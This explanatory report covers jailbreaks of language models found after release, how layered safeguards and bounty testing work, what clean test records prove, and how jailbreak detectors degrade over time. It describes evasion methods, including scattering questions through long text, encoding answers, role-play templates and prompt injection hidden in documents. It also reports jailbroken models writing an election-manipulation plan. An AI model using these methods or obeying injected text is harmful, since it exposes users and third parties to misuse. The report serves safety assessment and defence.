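# Jailbreaks found after a language model is released, and how evaluators judge whether the model is ready for use

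## What a late jailbreak is and what a readiness assessment asks

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to reply to users' requests. Recent models can also run code, search the web and operate other software. Developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and add further checks around them. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to produce what this training and these checks are meant to prevent. Developers and outside testers look for jailbreaks before a model's release. Users and researchers keep finding them afterwards, and whoever approved the model then has to decide whether the approval still holds.

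Suppose a publisher puts a chatbot on its website to discuss a new detective novel and instructs it never to name the murderer. A reader who asks outright gets a polite refusal. The reader then asks for a newspaper report dated the morning after the last chapter, and the chatbot writes one that names the murderer. The reader got the name without altering the software, by asking for it in a form that the publisher's instruction did not cover.

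The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on AI, NIST (2025), classes a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack", in which the attacker is the person using the model and the attack consists of what they send to it. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, defines the term more broadly to include tampering with a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Tampering requires a copy of the weights, which anyone can download if the model is openly published. Customers of a model that runs on its developer's servers can normally only send it prompts.

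### Narrow jailbreaks, universal jailbreaks and prompt injection

Unlike the newspaper trick, which yields one fact about one book, a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across many different prohibited requests. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the best-known early example. Users of the first ChatGPT could attach a block of text known as "Do Anything Now" to almost any forbidden question to get an answer.

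Papers differ on how many requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal, so a developer's announcement that testers found no universal jailbreak can mean different things. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, defines a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds on a majority of the target questions in one domain. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines it more strictly, as a simple recipe that turns any question into one the model answers as fully as it would without safeguards. The main result in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is closer to the stricter definition. After 1,700 hours of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat a system's safeguards, no attack on the final system had drawn answers to all eight target questions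 in the detail an undefended model would give. An attack that answered six of the eight would meet the majority definition without contradicting that result.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also describes a class of minor jailbreaks. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably innocent, as a safety margin. It calls a jailbreak minor if the jailbreak gets these requests, or sometimes ambiguous ones, past the filters but does not work for the core harmful requests.

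Prompt injection involves a different attacker. Here someone hides hostile instructions in a document or web page that the model will read. A user might ask an assistant to compare restaurants from their online reviews, and one review might contain a line telling any AI system to rank that restaurant first. The user has done nothing wrong and gets a bad answer. NIST traces the weakness to the way language models take in instructions and data through the same channel, and observes that the victim is in many cases the model's own user. (NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection. Its "direct" kind, in which users override an operator's instructions, overlaps with jailbreaking.)

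### The path of one request

Safeguards, in the broad sense, are everything that limits misuse of a deployed model. A request to a commercial model goes through several of them in turn, and each uses different information.

Checks start with the account, where a provider can require customers to prove who they are. This also makes it harder for someone it has banned to return under a new name. Identity matters because the wording of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. In its list of what its cybersecurity filters block, Anthropic says that a hired security tester and a criminal may do the same things, and that the difference is who is doing the work and with what authorization. An account check can supply that context only to the extent that the provider has collected it. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic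 suspended the model for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

Next, an input classifier checks the prompt. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that flags or blocks harmful text. An input classifier can stop an openly dangerous request before the model starts to respond, but it examines only the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful question through a long, innocent-looking text, so that the question became apparent only when the model reassembled it.

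The model itself then processes the whole conversation, and its refusal training is the one safeguard that can draw on everything the model has learned about language and the world. NIST describes two broad ways in which manual jailbreaks defeat this training. Attackers can set one part of the model's training against another, usually its training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. They can also exploit the fact that a model learns to understand far more kinds of text than its safety training included, so it may understand an unusually phrased request but fail to refuse it. Refusal training also gives the model no way to check facts about the user, such as whether someone who claims to be a doctor is one.

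An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. If it reads only the answer, an attacker can evade it by having the model reply in a code or an extended metaphor that makes sense only when read with the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an "exchange classifier", which judges each part of the answer together with the prompt. Red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older system of separate input and output classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. That is roughly half the rate, though two vulnerabilities are too few for a reliable comparison. The new classifier also took about 50 percent more compute to run.

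Disguising a request can also hurt the attacker by making the model's answers less accurate. The same researchers tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of hard science questions, and its score fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent under one attack of this type and to 32.3 percent under another. The gap between the two attacks worried them because it suggested that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

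Log review comes last, after the user already has the answer. Human or automated reviewers can compare many conversations and notice a pattern that no single exchange reveals. They can then ban an account or pass the technique to the people who maintain the classifiers. But they can review only stored data, and some business customers have contracts under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers. Anthropic changed those terms for its most capable models from June 9, 2026. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that by September the company was retreating after customers objected. Anthropic plans a monitoring system meant to work without the company holding the data. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, eligible customers can use Fable 5 with no retention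 until that system reaches them, which leaves later reviewers little to read.

A jailbreak has to get past all the layers that act in real time. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, count an attack as successful only if the input filter passes the prompt, the output filter passes the model's answer, and a judge finds that the answer achieves the harmful goal. Most earlier studies had checked only the last condition. When the researchers added filters to models that are now old, nearly every technique they tried was caught by at least one filter. But the protection depends heavily on which filter a company has installed. For one automated attack on the model Llama-2-7B, 57 percent of the harmful samples got past OpenAI's moderation filter at both stages, compared with 2 percent for PromptGuard.

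Multiplying the miss rates of several layers of defense gives their combined miss rate only if the layers fail independently. If they do, three layers that each miss one attack in ten should together miss one in a thousand. But NIST warns that detection systems may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor, and an attacker who can try repeatedly is searching for exactly those inputs.

### Why new jailbreaks appear after release

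The simplest reason jailbreaks turn up after release is that the public has more people and more time than a test team. Clymer and colleagues note that safeguards can become less effective as the pool of adversaries grows, and NIST cautions that evaluations may understate what people with more time, resources or luck could find. The exchange-classifier test found two serious holes in 226,000 queries, or about one in 113,000. At that rate, a million attempts of similar quality would be expected to turn up around nine. Most members of the public are less skilled than paid red-teamers, but together they make far more attempts.

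Attack methods also improve after a model is released. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models and their safeguards, developed an automated method that refines an attack using only the model's responses. A model approved that January had passed tests based on earlier methods. CNAS credits the new method with starting a period in which jailbreaks are easier to find.

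The product can also change after release. A developer may connect the model to new tools or let it work for hours on its own, and outsiders can make similar changes. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists new agent frameworks, the software that lets a model carry out long tasks, among the outside developments that can alter what users get from a model. Longer tasks give an attacker more places to intervene and more to gain, since a jailbroken model with tools can act as well as write. A jailbreak that works in single exchanges can also carry over to long tasks. CNAS reports that AISI found one for Fable 5 within hours and extended it to long tasks with tools within days.

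Safeguards also change after release. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier and retrained it, which cut those diversions by about 85 percent in its tests. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and research with both peaceful and hostile uses. But the retrained classifier blocks a different set of requests from the version testers attacked before launch, so a jailbreak attempt that failed then could succeed after the update.

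The phrase "late-stage jailbreak" has no settled technical use. Here it means a jailbreak that someone first finds after the developer has released the model. The weakness may have been present at release, or a later change to the product may have created it, in which case the original tests could not have found it. A late-stage jailbreak need not be severe. The newspaper trick would count if a reader discovered it a month after the chatbot was released.

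### What a readiness assessment asks

A readiness assessment is a structured decision on whether an organisation may release a model, or use it for a stated purpose, and on what conditions. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If that is right, an assessor who required a model to have no jailbreaks would never approve one, so it is more useful to ask in what circumstances a model can be jailbroken and to what extent.

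A readiness assessment starts with the model's intended use, because that determines what the safeguards have to do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers turn a rule about users ("users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model") into a requirement on the system ("safeguards must prevent users from doing so"), and name the attackers they have in mind. The choice of attacker can decide the result, because evidence that a system makes a novice give up is little evidence that it would stop an expert. Clymer and colleagues analyze the case of a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Anthropic's account of its biology safeguards describes a concern about experienced actors who can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

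Next, the assessor has to estimate the residual risk, which is the expected harm that remains once all safeguards are in place. Expected harm depends on both how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, so a small chance of mass casualties can outweigh frequent minor abuse. OpenAI's procedure, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, requires a report that describes each route to severe harm, the safeguards against it, the evidence that they work, and the residual risk. An internal group then judges whether the safeguards are enough for that deployment.

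Assessors disagree about what to measure that risk against. OpenAI's group also considers the baseline risk from comparable models that other companies have already deployed, while Clymer and colleagues count only the harm an assistant adds compared with a world without it. Considering other models is reasonable because blocking one achieves little if an attacker can get the same help from another. The danger is that every developer uses its competitors to justify weaker safeguards, and standards fall across the industry. OpenAI tries to prevent this by committing to keep its own safeguards more protective than those of a less careful competitor.

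An assessment also needs a plan for noticing and repairing failures. The institute's principles call for regular reassessment and make the adequacy of that schedule part of the readiness decision. The speed of repair affects how much risk is tolerable at the start. A company that needs a month to fix a broken safeguard has to show that the risk would be tolerable during that month.

### Public release and use inside an agency

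The answers to these questions change when a government agency adopts a model for its own staff. After a public release, the likely attackers are strangers with accounts, and the people they might hurt are mostly third parties, such as the victims of a cyberattack. An agency knows who its users are and can screen them, restrict what they do and discipline them, so account-level controls are far more effective than they can be on a public website. A staff member who gets the model to write prohibited text is usually a smaller concern, although NIST notes that direct prompting can also extract private information the model holds for a task, and a curious insider might try that.

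Hostile text is more likely to reach an agency through its documents. For example, a benefits office might use a model to summarise applicants' letters, and one letter might contain a hidden line instructing the model to report that all the paperwork is in order. The office would then pay out on a false summary even though every employee had behaved properly. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists this type of injection, along with the poisoning of training data, among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. These attacks can leak records, corrupt decisions and cause unauthorised actions in the agency's own systems. Training a model to refuse questions about weapons does little to prevent any of these harms.

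For such settings, NIST advises designing the surrounding system on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output once hostile people can reach it. The benefits office, for example, could let the model draft summaries but not approve payments, and let it open only the file it is summarizing. An assessor can check those limits without knowing which jailbreak or injection will be found next.

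An agency that is unwilling to let a vendor store its prompts also has to review the logs itself or go without review. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a compromise for organisations with strict privacy duties, to be phased in from autumn 2026. The vendor's system does automated monitoring, but the data is stored in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls.

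## Jailbreaks that testing before release did not find

By January 2026, red-teamers had made about 198,000 attempts to get past the filters around Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, in roughly 1,700 hours of work, without finding a universal jailbreak. That April, UK AISI found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The two results are compatible, because the models, the filters and the forbidden subjects all differed. But an assessor often has little more than a clean test record to go on, and the details of the January test help show how far such a record can be trusted.

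### The January 2026 test

The test was a bug bounty, a programme in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws. HackerOne, a firm that runs such programmes, helped organise it. Cunningham and colleagues report that participants looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Language models were used to draw up a list of points for each question and check how many an answer covered. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as the answer from a model without safeguards.

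By that measure no attack succeeded on all eight questions, so the test found no universal jailbreak by the strict standard. It found one by the majority standard, an attack that succeeded on more than five questions after 30 hours of work. The researchers classed it as a "high-risk vulnerability". An attack that drew 45 percent of the detail on every question would fall below the halfway mark and not appear in the results, although that much detail might be plenty for some purposes.

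The paper also has results for three earlier designs. The first used separate input and output classifiers, and the second replaced them with an exchange classifier. In the third, a classifier that uses little compute reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. The final design replaces the low-compute classifier with a probe, a tiny detector that reads the model's internal activity while the model writes.

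| Design | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Breaks on all eight questions | High-risk breaks per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 8.8 |
| Final | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 5.1 |

The final design has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single break. If the design were as easy to break as the two-stage one, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk breaks on average, and testers would see one or none about half the time. The evidence for its other advantages is much stronger. It needs about a fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier, and it flagged only 0.05 percent of requests in a month-long trial on real traffic.

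### What a count of zero proves

When *n* attempts to find a universal jailbreak all fail, a standard statistical method gives an upper limit on the chance that an attempt succeeds. The method assumes that every attempt has the same small chance *p* of success and that no attempt affects any other, so the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 95 percent confidence, the upper limit is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 198,000 attempts, the limit is about 0.0015 percent, or one success in 66,000 attempts.

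Even if its assumptions hold, this allows for up to 15 universal jailbreaks in every million attempts. The assumptions are the bigger problem, because people who attack a filter see what it blocked, change something and try again. The red-teamers averaged about 114 attempts an hour, and at that pace most attempts were probably small variations on the one before. The one high-risk break took 30 hours, or some 3,400 attempts at the average rate, and it would be odd to treat the failed attempts before it as independent.

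It makes more sense to count campaigns. If a serious campaign takes 30 hours, as that one did, then 1,736 hours of red-teaming amount to about 58 campaigns, and the same arithmetic gives an upper limit of about 5 percent per campaign. The only attack that beat the exchange classifier on all eight questions took 100 hours. If that is the right length, the test contained about 17 campaigns and the limit is about 16 percent. Nobody knows the right length, so neither figure is an estimate. But the upper limit from the same clean record is 0.0015 percent or 16 percent depending on what the assessor counts, and the second number is the relevant one for a determined attacker.

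The calculation also assumes that later attackers will resemble the testers, and this assumption failed for the two-stage design. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for it in 569,000 attempts, which by the simple formula puts the success rate below one in 190,000. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bound may well have been right for the bounty participants, but it didn't cover people with better skills and tools, whom assessors worry about most.

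A clean test record can also become out of date. CNAS describes the January result as the first time Anthropic's defences had achieved zero universal jailbreaks, but an earlier version of the filters had already gone unbeaten in a private bounty. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on it and nobody got answers to more than five of ten questions, which counts as zero by either definition. When red-teamers later attacked a system of the same general design, they found the four complete breaks in the first row of the table, after 27 hours on average. The comparison is imperfect because the questions and the exact system had changed. Still, the later red-teamers had learned to scatter a question through a longer text and to have the model disguise its answer, and the earlier testers'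 longer record of failure had not revealed these techniques.

Anthropic had also run 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts against those early filters. The share that succeeded fell from 86 percent without the filters to 4.4 percent with them. The statistical formula is more reliable here because a fixed list of prompts doesn't change in response to what the filter blocks. People do change their prompts when they are blocked, so the result is a poor guide to what they will do.

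In February 2026, UK AISI developed an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks for both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, so success rates measured in January no longer applied. Publishing a jailbreak has a similar effect, because until the developer repairs the filter, anyone who copies the jailbreak has a good chance of succeeding on the first try.

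Hours of expert effort are a better measure because they at least indicate which attackers a safeguard will discourage. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk on UK AISI's work, Xander Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. This fits the "roughly 40-fold improvement" in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute had still broken every system it tested. Davies also found that a model's general ability predicts little about how well it resists jailbreaks, accounting for about 10 percent of the variation. He credits the gains to engineering effort, so developers can't rely on greater ability alone to make a model resistant.

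### UK AISI's results for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on all the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over many steps. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

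The same thing happened with the next model, GPT-5.6. Penligent, a security company whose blog summarises OpenAI's safety report on the model, writes that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. They also did not seem to reduce the model's skill, unlike the disguises that made Claude Opus 4 much less accurate in Anthropic's tests. OpenAI reproduced the specific attacks and blocked them before release, but UK AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

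Fable 5 is harder to interpret because the published statements about it seem to conflict. Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026, as a version of its most capable model, Mythos 5, with extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which sets out the model's tests, describes breaking the model's cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Yet SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that the jailbreak found by UK AISI worked on the final launch version. UK AISI had found it within hours and extended it to tasks of many steps after about two days. Both statements can be true if "difficult" refers to the skill required. Most people could not match a few hours of work by a specialist government team, though a foreign intelligence service perhaps could.

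SC Media also reports Anthropic's statement that no universal jailbreaks were found. The statement follows a description of work by another tester, Trajectory Labs, which spent five days getting the older Claude Opus 4.8, fitted with Fable's safeguards, to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. Anthropic pointed out that this work involved an earlier version of the safeguards. The statement may apply only to that work, in which case it doesn't conflict with UK AISI's finding.

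If Anthropic meant it to cover all the testing, then whether it is true depends on how "universal" is defined. UK AISI's jailbreak worked on requests about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A technique that works on these but fails on other kinds of cyber misuse would not be universal by a strict standard. By the majority standard, it would depend on how many of the test questions were about vulnerabilities. The definition would matter little to an attacker who wants to break into a particular company, because they need help only with exploits, and a jailbreak too narrow to count as universal can still provide that.

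Anthropic reported the UK AISI result in its launch documents, so it released Fable 5 knowing that specialists could jailbreak it. The jailbreak therefore doesn't count as late-stage, and the testing worked as intended. Anthropic accepted some residual risk, but its public wording made this hard to see, since someone who reads "no universal jailbreaks" may well think that nobody had jailbroken the model. Later that month, it similarly described the jailbreak that Amazon researchers had reported after launch as "narrow" and "non-universal". For the successor model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote instead that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. That is closer to what an assessor needs to know, because it concerns how much harm a jailbreak could do. The two statements can't be compared, however, because a universal jailbreak of modest severity would contradict the older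 wording but not the newer one.

### Discoveries by outsiders

After release, someone with no connection to the developer may find a jailbreak, and others often first learn of it from a public announcement. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Such disputes are hard for outsiders to settle. Requests that Fable 5's cyber classifiers flag go to the weaker Opus 4.8, so an answer on a cyber topic doesn't by itself prove that anyone got past the classifiers. Someone has to check whether the answer contains help that Opus 4.8 would have refused or been unable to give.

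Journalists have also found jailbreaks. *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a long conversation in which the publication *Transformer* kept pressing Claude Opus 4.6, two weeks before the US midterms, until it wrote an 11-page plan for a social media campaign to discourage Americans from voting. The plan included 135 fake personas and an estimate of how likely the operation was to be noticed. Election manipulation is very different from the eight weapons questions in Anthropic's bounty, and a safeguard can do very well in the domain its developer tests hardest but still fail in others.

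Criminals have little reason to disclose the jailbreaks they use. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reported that a Russian-speaking hacker called Trim had built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. Trim's business depends on the jailbreaks continuing to work, so Claude's developer can't expect Trim to report them. The developer has to notice the misuse in its own logs or hear about it from security researchers who come across the product.

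### Where a finder can report

People who want to report a jailbreak have few channels for doing so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that these channels are too narrow, too secretive and too much under the control of the companies being criticised. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that red-teams models for developers and governments and so has some stake in how the reporting system develops.

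By their account, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both run bounties for CBRN jailbreaks. A researcher has to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement, and submit findings that the company grades against criteria the researcher can't see. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from discussing jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's consent, "even resolved ones". Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

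In October 2025, Barton-Cooper tried one of the informal routes by emailing xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He has not published the prompt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also point out that bounty agreements don't clearly allow participants to warn other companies whose models are vulnerable to the same technique, so the first developer to receive the report may be the only one able to act on it.

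Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it points users to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples. They also tried the buttons and found that a user can mark a response as unsafe but has nowhere to describe the method that produced it, which a developer would need to know to fix the problem. Google may still be right that the underlying weakness takes years to fix, but that hardly justifies refusing reports of particular jailbreaks in the meantime.

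The secrecy rules are easier to defend, because a report about a chemical weapons jailbreak may contain both a working attack and its dangerous output, and publishing it early could do real harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep prompts and outputs confidential, but they would let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a repair or a fixed waiting period. They would also let researchers tell governments and other affected developers. A general description of a jailbreak that no longer works seems to pose little or no danger, and forbidding one mainly keeps the public from learning how often safeguards fail.

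Anthropic has already moved towards more open reporting of cyber jailbreaks. After the US government's intervention over Fable 5, it opened a programme that accepts reports from anyone, requires no non-disclosure agreement, and allows publication once the researcher has agreed the timing with the company. Researchers may also send the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, since the CBRN bounty remains closed even though the potential harm there is at least as great. One weakness of the new programme is that it pays nothing. Anthropic has warned that without well-paid, legitimate channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market, and the example of Trim suggests that buyers exist.

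Grading is also a problem, because a developer that wants to announce that no universal jailbreak was found has a reason to grade submissions too low, and researchers outside the company can't check its grading. The leading developers' draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks would help if someone other than the developer applied it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that fear of lawsuits keeps companies silent, because a written record of a known risk could help a plaintiff prove negligence. This is plausible, but an overworked safety team could also explain the silence, and their evidence is circumstantial: a general warning from legal scholars in 2024, and OpenAI's support, later withdrawn, for a bill to limit developers' liability.

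An assessor can infer little from an absence of reports after release if most people who find jailbreaks have no usable way to report them and some of the rest have signed away the right to speak. Few jailbreaks would then become public whether the safeguards were strong or weak. FAR.AI combined simple techniques that were already public and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two out of four leading models, which gives a sense of what may be going unreported.

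### When a reported jailbreak still works

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive jailbreak reports, grade them, alert every affected company and publish figures on how long repairs take. They would base it on the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has done much the same for ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's existing process.

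In April 2025, CERT/CC published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, a notice about two techniques that affected several companies' models. One, called Inception, relied on an imagined scenario. The security researcher Dave Kuszmar has since described a larger set of such techniques, which work on nearly all major language models according to AInauten's *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*. Kuszmar wants companies to slow the deployment of these systems until far more research has been done on their safety.

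iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site from December 2026, takes up what happened next. Kuszmar had found seven jailbreaks, working with colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute, and Claude was vulnerable to two of them. He reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock market flotation he tried Inception again, with exactly the same prompts, and by his account it worked. He also complains that the company doesn't answer his emails.

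This is Kuszmar's own account, and a single run by an independent tester would do much to confirm or refute it. If he is right, Anthropic may have blocked the prompts in 2025 and lost the protection in a later model or filter update. Or it may have decided that the answers were too harmless to act on, though that is easier to believe of a petrol bomb recipe than of advice on enriching uranium, and Kuszmar says his techniques produced both. Or "resolved" may have meant only that someone closed the report. In any of these cases, routinely running previously reported prompts against each new version would have shown that these still worked.

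A clearing house would not automatically prevent this. CERT/CC alerted the public to Inception, but it cannot make a company repair anything. Publishing repair times would put some pressure on developers. Those times would be misleading if they were counted only until the developer declared a case resolved, so the clearing house would need to try the jailbreak again itself.

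## Ten months of chat traffic: how a jailbreak detector ages

If few outsiders report jailbreaks, a developer has to find most of them in its own traffic. It can use a detector, a system that tries to recognise jailbreak attempts whether or not it also blocks them. A detector learns from past jailbreaks while users keep inventing new ones, so a detector that works well at release may work less well later. Engineers call this distribution shift, which means that the inputs a system receives change over time until they no longer resemble the data it learned from.

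In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a jailbreak detector becomes outdated. The researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, compiled dated prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and ran it on the other nine, then tested two ways of keeping up with new attacks.

### Where the prompts came from

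AI companies rarely share their customers' conversations, so the researchers built a substitute from public sources. It contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreak templates and voted on whether they worked. A template is the reusable part of a jailbreak, with a gap for the forbidden request. The Internet Archive had saved 188 copies of the site's data during 2023, which let the researchers follow the votes for 76 templates. The votes didn't show how often people used each template, so the researchers simulated ten uses a day. Each simulated user was equally likely to be a novice, who tends to pick templates with many votes, or an enthusiast, who tends to pick those whose votes are rising fastest. The researchers filled each gap with a different harmful request so that a detector could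 not succeed by memorising the requests.

Another 900 or so come from JailbreakHub, a collection of dated posts from Reddit, Discord and similar sites. Many entries labelled as jailbreaks contained no request or worked for only one request. The researchers sorted 2,674 entries, partly by keyword and partly by hand, and kept about a third.

The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. To find jailbreaks among them, the researchers had a model answer every prompt, ran the answers through OpenAI's filter for toxic text, and read the 1,200 prompts whose answers the filter flagged. They found 54 jailbreaks. Any jailbreak that failed against this model would have stayed among the harmless prompts.

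In the ten months of traffic, the harmless prompts and their dates are real, but the daily mix of jailbreaks is mostly simulated, and about three-quarters of the jailbreaks reuse the same 76 templates. That probably makes detection easier than it would be on a live service.

### How the detector declined

A detector gives each prompt a score and flags the prompt if the score is above a threshold chosen by the operator. A lower threshold catches more jailbreaks but also flags more harmless prompts. The false negative rate (the share of jailbreaks missed) therefore means little without the false positive rate (the share of harmless prompts flagged).

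Piet and colleagues used a language model with three billion parameters to detect jailbreaks. After training on the first month of traffic, it missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks. Nine months later it missed 5.5 percent. With the threshold set so that it flagged 0.1 percent of harmless prompts, it missed 4.2 percent of jailbreaks over the whole period, plus or minus two percentage points across ten runs.

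An operator could easily overlook this slow decline because missed jailbreaks raise no alarms. The alarm count can fall in the same way whether the detector is getting worse or attacks are becoming less common. The operator can tell which is happening only by checking some of the traffic that the detector let through.

### Retraining a detector on its own labels

People could label new prompts every week to retrain the detector, but this is expensive. The first of the study's two methods, the Continuous Detector, needs human labels only for the first month. After that, it uses self-training, in which the current detector labels each week's prompts as jailbreaks or harmless. The system adds these prompts to the training data as if every label were correct, trains a new detector on everything collected so far, and uses that detector to label the next week's prompts.

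A detector can learn from its own labels as long as each new version of a jailbreak keeps enough of the last one. Suppose a popular template asks the model to play a character without rules, and in June users add a paragraph that threatens the character with a penalty for refusing. The detector still recognises the opening, labels the prompt a jailbreak, and learns from the new paragraph as well. If users drop the old opening in July, the detector can now recognise the jailbreak from the paragraph they added in June.

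In the main experiment, at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the self-trained detector missed 0.3 percent of jailbreaks, the same share as a detector retrained each week on human labels for every prompt.

The result depended on how much human-labeled data the detector started with. When the researchers provided human labels for only one week instead of a month, the self-trained detector missed 2.5 percent of jailbreaks at a 1 percent false positive rate, while a detector that was never retrained missed 2.0 percent. Retraining monthly instead of weekly raised the self-trained detector's miss rate to 3.3 percent. Weekly retraining on human labels lowered the miss rate to 0.2 percent. The researchers also tried retraining only the detector's final layer, which takes less computation, and self-training again did slightly worse than no retraining. They ran each of these extra tests only once,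 so small differences may be noise, but the gap between retraining on human labels and retraining on the detector's own labels is too large to dismiss.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) offers some support for the idea that public jailbreaks change slowly. The researchers collected 2.2 million public conversations and found that, in WildChat, the complexity of users' messages stayed roughly stable over time. But they measured features such as length, vocabulary and how well the text compresses, which could miss a new trick that is as short and simple as an old one. They also warn that experts could develop more sophisticated jailbreaks for ordinary users to copy, in which case the change would be sudden.

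### Checking what a suspect prompt does

The second method, Active Monitoring, is meant for sudden changes. It ignores whether a prompt resembles earlier jailbreaks and tests whether the prompt works as one:

1. A filter checks the model's answer to the user. If the answer is not toxic or harmful, the process stops, which keeps the cost down.
2. A language model separates the suspected template from the harmful request. It did this correctly in 95 percent of test cases.
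3. The system puts ten known harmful requests into the template, one at a time, and sends each result to a small model that normally refuses them.
4. The filter checks the ten answers and counts how many different types of harm they contain, such as violence or self-harm. Five or more types count as a jailbreak.

Counting types of harm matters because a model may ignore the inserted request and keep answering the original one. A long violent story might produce ten violent answers whichever requests the system inserts. Those answers count as one type of harm, so the story stays below the threshold, while a real universal jailbreak should produce ten different types.

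Active Monitoring did worse than the Continuous Detector on ordinary jailbreaks, as the following error rates show.

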